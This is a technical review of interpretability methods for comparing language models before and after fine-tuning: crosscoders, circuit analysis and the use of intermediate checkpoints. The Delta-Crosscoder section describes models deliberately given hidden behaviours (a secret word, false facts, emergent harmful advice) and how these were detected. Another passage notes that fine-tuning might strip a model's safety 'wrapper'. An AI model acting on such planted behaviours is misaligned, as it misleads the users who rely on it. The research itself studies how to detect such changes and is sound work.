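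In an error called complete shrinkage, the penalty on the lengths of a feature's two directions shrinks the base model's direction to zero. This can happen when a concept is weaker in the base model. The base model's part of the concept then ends up in the reconstruction error.

In the other error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. For example, it might represent refusals with one feature in the chat model and another in the base model. If both are active on the same text, the penalty is the same as for one shared feature, so training does not favor merging them. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of features that pointed in the same direction.

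To detect these errors, they take the chat direction of a suspect feature and find the scale $\beta$ at which it best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - a^m(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

For a truly new feature, $\nu$ should be near 0. If the best scale is 0.9 in the chat model and 0.72 in the base model (invented numbers), $\nu$ is 0.8 and the concept is nearly as strong in the base model. To tell the errors apart, the researchers repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the part it failed to reconstruct. A high ratio in the reconstruction suggests decoupling, and one in the leftover part suggests shrinkage.

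Most of the 3,176 features classified as chat-only using a standard crosscoder failed this test, while most of the chat-only features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The BatchTopK design keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and has no penalty on length.

The researchers also checked whether the features mattered to the chat model's behaviour. They added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's own. They took the BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat model and split them in half by relative norm. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the relative norm did not identify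 the features that mattered.

A better crosscoder largely prevented both errors, while more checkpoints would not have prevented either. The question about history applies only to the features that still appear with the better crosscoder, such as those for refusing harmful requests, detecting false statements by the user, and answering questions about the model's own experiences.

A comparison of Gemma's base and chat models would give the same result for two different histories of the chat model's refusal features. SFT could have created one broad refusal feature that preference training later split into several with different triggers, or SFT could have created them all at once and the later stages left them unchanged. In both cases, the finding that the chat model has these features and the base model doesn't would hold, and so would the claim that they formed somewhere in post-training.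 Checkpoints would narrow the claim to a particular stage, which matters because Shi and colleagues found that SFT and RL produce very different numbers of model-specific features.

A feature could also have formed in pretraining, vanished before pretraining ended and returned in post-training. It would then be wrong to say that chat-tuning introduced the feature. This history seems unlikely for features tied to the chat format, such as the about 40% of chat-only features that respond mainly to the markers separating the user's messages from the model's.

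Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. For example, a base-model feature for questions about feelings might have narrowed to questions about the model's own feelings. Intermediate checkpoints could show this kind of change happening gradually. A crosscoder trained on more checkpoints wouldn't show it, because it gives each feature the same activation pattern at every checkpoint. Training one dictionary and adapting it to each successive checkpoint might work.

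### Features that researchers planted

A method is easier to judge when researchers already know what fine-tuning changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour. Two had learned a false fact, one hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six gave harmful advice on subjects well beyond their training data.

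Narrow fine-tuning like this changes activations only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without a feature for the change. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert (a^B - a^A) - (W^B - W^A)\, z_\Delta \rVert^2$$

Here $a^A$ and $a^B$ are the activations of the original and tuned models, $W^A$ and $W^B$ are their decoders, and $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the reserved features. The term is small when these features predict how the activations changed.

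The method found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models. An older crosscoder design succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active features succeeded on four. For a budget of 200, the paper reports a total of four successes but lists five. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, every reserved feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

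The reported false-positive rate of 0% is misleading because it counts misses, meaning models for which a method found nothing useful. False positives in the usual sense were common, since in most settings only one of the top three features had any systematic effect.

One of the models learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. It might have first learned to write about baking in general and picked up the claim later, or it might have learned the claim almost immediately. Either way, the feature controls the behaviour in the finished model, and the fine-tuning is responsible, because the starting model is known. Examining intermediate checkpoints would not change this conclusion.

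Another of the paper's conclusions is less secure. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations made that model endorse the oven claim too. For the harmful-advice models, Kassem and colleagues interpret a similar result as a capability that was present but normally inactive. But the original model's later layers may just respond to an injected signal about hot ovens as they would to a sentence in the prompt, even if the model never produced that signal itself. Researchers could measure how active the direction is in the original model on ordinary text, then use checkpoints to see whether fine-tuning strengthened an existing signal or built a new one.

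### A circuit that fine-tuning improved

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. A typical prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that completes these prompts as well as the full model. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. One of these, Goat, was fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights.

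| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | The same arithmetic, training all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored almost zero. The heads also had the same roles in every model. Some located the right object by its position, and others fetched its name. When the researchers copied the outputs of the name-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B, it became as accurate as the tuned model. They conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" how the model works.

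The table already qualifies this conclusion. Goat gained 16 points, but the original 72 heads account for only seven of them. The other nine depend on other heads, and the circuits the researchers found in Goat and FLoat have 175 heads. The new heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so the algorithm seems unchanged, but fine-tuning added heads to the circuit as well as improving it.

Arithmetic training could have reached the same endpoint after damaging the circuit and rebuilding it in the same heads, or after other heads took over for a while, as they often do in pretraining. It would still be true that the same heads do the same job before and after fine-tuning, but it would be false that the circuit "persists", if "persists" means that it worked throughout. Goat and FLoat reached almost the same result by two training methods, so the outcome may not depend much on the training path,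 but the circuit could still have changed temporarily in either run.

Prakash and colleagues suggested studying the changes during fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, but on different tasks, choosing maths problems that base models do badly. On sums with numbers up to 300, for example, LoRA raised accuracy from 18% to about 78%. They searched for a circuit in Pythia 1.4B before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. The circuit changed less and less between checkpoints, and its connections changed two to three times as much as its components. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires circuits, contrary to earlier work that found it only added components.

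The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well, and its fine-tuning data was about something else. Connections should also change more than components in almost any comparison, because a component stays in a circuit as long as one of its connections does.

Some of the changes may also be noise from the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) searched a single GPT-2 model for the circuit for one task 330 times, with different settings. Of the 464 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints under one main set of settings, which should reduce the noise. Searching the same checkpoint twice would show how much remains.

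Their measure of change doesn't reveal detours either. It averages the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so a connection that leaves the circuit and returns counts the same as two connections that leave for good. The circuit's directness (its net change divided by its total change) would separate the two cases. The steady decline in changes is some evidence against a late detour in these runs, but it fits well with an early one.

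### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a small "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. If so, fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove a safety wrapper.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer to count certain letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could count *a* and add one. After this fine-tuning, the model counted *a* poorly. But when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability, and a simple classifier could still read the number of *a*s from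 the activations.

The pruning result is strong evidence that the ability is present in the finished model, because removing a few neurons is unlikely to rebuild an ability that had been deleted. The researchers also recorded accuracy throughout fine-tuning, so their evidence isn't limited to the endpoints.

The evidence from their language models is weaker. They trained models on simple stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. With one method, the share of stories with a twist rose from 44% to 81% in 30 steps. In a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining, it rose from 12% to 31%. All but one of the experiment's percentages are close to multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. The difference between 13 stories and 5 is still fairly clear, but smaller differences could easily be chance.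 Fast relearning also doesn't prove that the ability was intact, because a partly destroyed ability might return quickly too.

The wrapper could be just one stage of fine-tuning. A model might learn a wrapper first, because that takes the smallest change, and then lose the unused ability underneath if training continues. Another model might keep the ability indefinitely, and the two could look the same when training stopped. The first history is plausible because, in the same study, classifiers recovered less of the old ability after fine-tuning with a higher learning rate when that ability was only loosely relevant to the new task. Checkpoints from a longer run could narrow the general claim to short fine-tuning at a low learning rate, where the finding would probably still hold.

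### Models with no common starting point

Some comparisons involve models with no shared training history. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, which different companies trained separately. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. When they strengthened each feature in its own model on 30 prompts, the answers shifted in the expected direction.

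Neither model developed from the other, so no checkpoint lies between them. The comparison would look the same whether Qwen's feature came from its pretraining text or from later training. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from, so their conclusion would hold either way. Qwen's own checkpoints could show which stage of training produced its feature.

The main uncertainties are in the method. The American feature appeared with only two of three random seeds, and most of the features labelled exclusive didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. An exclusive feature also means only that the other model has no matching direction for the concept, and that model may still have the concept.

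The researchers also report finding the Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose name indicates that DeepSeek built it on Qwen3 8B. If so, the model may have inherited the feature, and the second finding isn't independent of the first.

| Conclusion | Different history with the same endpoints | Likely effect of intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's chat model has features that its base model lacks (Minder and colleagues) | The features formed in SFT, or in a later stage | Stands; narrows the origin to one stage |
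| One feature controls each planted behaviour (Kassem and colleagues) | The model learned the general topic first, or the exact behaviour at once | Stands |
| The planted behaviour was already latent in the original model (Kassem and colleagues) | Fine-tuning built the signal from nothing | Could overturn it |
| Fine-tuning enhances an existing circuit (Prakash and colleagues) | The circuit broke down and re-formed in the same heads | Narrows it to a before-and-after claim; could overturn "persists" |
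| Fine-tuning adds a wrapper over old abilities (Jain and colleagues) | The wrapper is a stage before the old ability disappears | Narrows it to short, gentle fine-tuning |
| Llama and Qwen have different political features (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) | The features came from pretraining, or from later training | Stands |

### Whether the base model is the real ancestor

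A before-and-after comparison assumes that the tuned model started from the base model. This is a safe assumption for Goat and Vicuna, whose makers fine-tuned the Llama-7B weights that Meta released. When a company releases both models, researchers have to rely on its account of how it made them.

Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes how Meta made the final base model by averaging several checkpoints from the end of pretraining. Post-training then took several rounds. For each of many prompts, Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 answers from the latest chat model and used the best one as training data for the next round.

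Meta also branched a coding model off the main pretraining run, trained it on another trillion tokens of mostly code, and used it to help write training examples for the chat models. It used a separate multilingual model to help collect data in other languages. Even a complete series of checkpoints from the Llama base model to the chat model would therefore leave out these two models, which influenced the chat model through its training data.

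Some tuned models have no public base model. Ai2 notes in its Olmo 3 report that Alibaba did not release one for Qwen3 32B. Anyone who compares that model with a smaller Qwen3 base model or the older Qwen2.5 32B is comparing it with a related model, not the one it was tuned from.

Ai2's own models have more than one line of descent too. For the 32B version of Olmo 3, Ai2 ran mid-training twice in parallel, with 100 billion tokens per run, and merged the results. If the merge was a plain average of the two sets of weights,

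$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + \theta_B)$$

then the merged model has two parents, and neither run need ever have passed through its weights. A mechanism that formed in only one run could be weaker in the merged model or fail to work. Similarly, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used checkpoints from three separate branches of OLMo 2 1B's second training stage, all of which start from the same first-stage model.

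A base model may also have already had some instruction training. Ai2, for example, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training. If a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version suggests that fine-tuning only enhances existing mechanisms, those mechanisms may have come from the same kind of data as the fine-tuning. A comparison that starts before mid-training could give a different answer.

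*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later Ai2 model whose post-training follows the Olmo 3 recipe. The model learns first from long reasoning traces, then from instructions answered without reasoning, and finally from preferences. The Instruct version therefore spends part of its training as a reasoning model. Features for long reasoning could form during that stage and fade later, and a comparison of the base and Instruct models would miss them.

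Researchers can partly check a model's ancestry from its weights. RL often leaves most weights unchanged, so two models whose weights mostly match exactly almost certainly have a common origin. But this doesn't prove that one is the parent of the other, since both could descend from a third model.

### Substitutes for missing checkpoints

If a developer hasn't released intermediate checkpoints, researchers can create points on a straight line between the two sets of weights:

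$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{end}}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. This needs no training, but it can mislead in both directions. Every weight on the line moves steadily from its first value to its last, so a weight that rose and fell back during training doesn't move at all.

The straight line between the endpoints can also contain a mechanism that never existed during training. Suppose a mechanism's strength is the product of two weights, and training takes one weight from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Halfway along the line, both weights are 0.5, so the strength is 0.25. But if training lowered the first weight to 0 before raising the second, the strength was 0 throughout training.

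Points on the line between two sets of weights can therefore show how a model behaves there, but not what happened in training. They are more informative for RL runs in which other evidence shows that the weights moved in an almost straight line. Weights that never occurred during training can still work well, as Meta's averaged base model shows.

Repeating the fine-tuning and saving checkpoints produces a real training history, though not the original one. This requires the data and the recipe, so it can't be done for Meta's own Llama assistant, but it can for a model like Goat. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat on Goat's data, so they could have looked for a temporary breakdown of the circuit by saving checkpoints from a run like that.

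One repeat of a training run shows that a history is possible, and several show how typical it is if they end up close to the original model. If an event happens in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it in all of $n$ repeats is $p^n$. Seeing it in five out of five repeats rules out only values of $p$ below about 55% at the 95% confidence level, and ten out of ten rules out values below about 74%.

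The remaining option is to study the same question in an open model family. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used OLMo 2 7B for a task similar to the box problem. Each prompt pairs several names with words and adds some distracting text, and the model must then give the word paired with one of the names. The model failed on 194 of 400 prompts before post-training, 58 after SFT, 49 after preference training and 48 after RL. Comparing only the endpoints would show the drop from 194 to 48, but not that 136 of the 146 fewer failures came with SFT.

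Ravulapalli and Chadha hadn't released the raw data and script behind these figures, so other researchers would have to repeat the measurements to check them. The result may also depend on the training recipe. In an Olmo 3 model trained with RL on code directly from the base model, accuracy on a version with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

The same run shows why researchers should refit their tools at each checkpoint. A classifier trained on the base model to read the right word from the activations fell from 86% to 71% accuracy on later checkpoints. Classifiers trained afresh at each checkpoint fell only to 79%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated classifier.

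Open suites also let researchers test the two-model method itself, by hiding the intermediate checkpoints and seeing which conclusions change. Bayazit and colleagues did something similar when they checked their three-checkpoint crosscoders against pairwise comparisons. For closed models, a result from OLMo is only a guide to what to look for. SFT may account for most of the improvement on tasks like this in Llama or Gemma too, but Meta and Google used different data and training stages, so confirming it would require checkpoints from their models.
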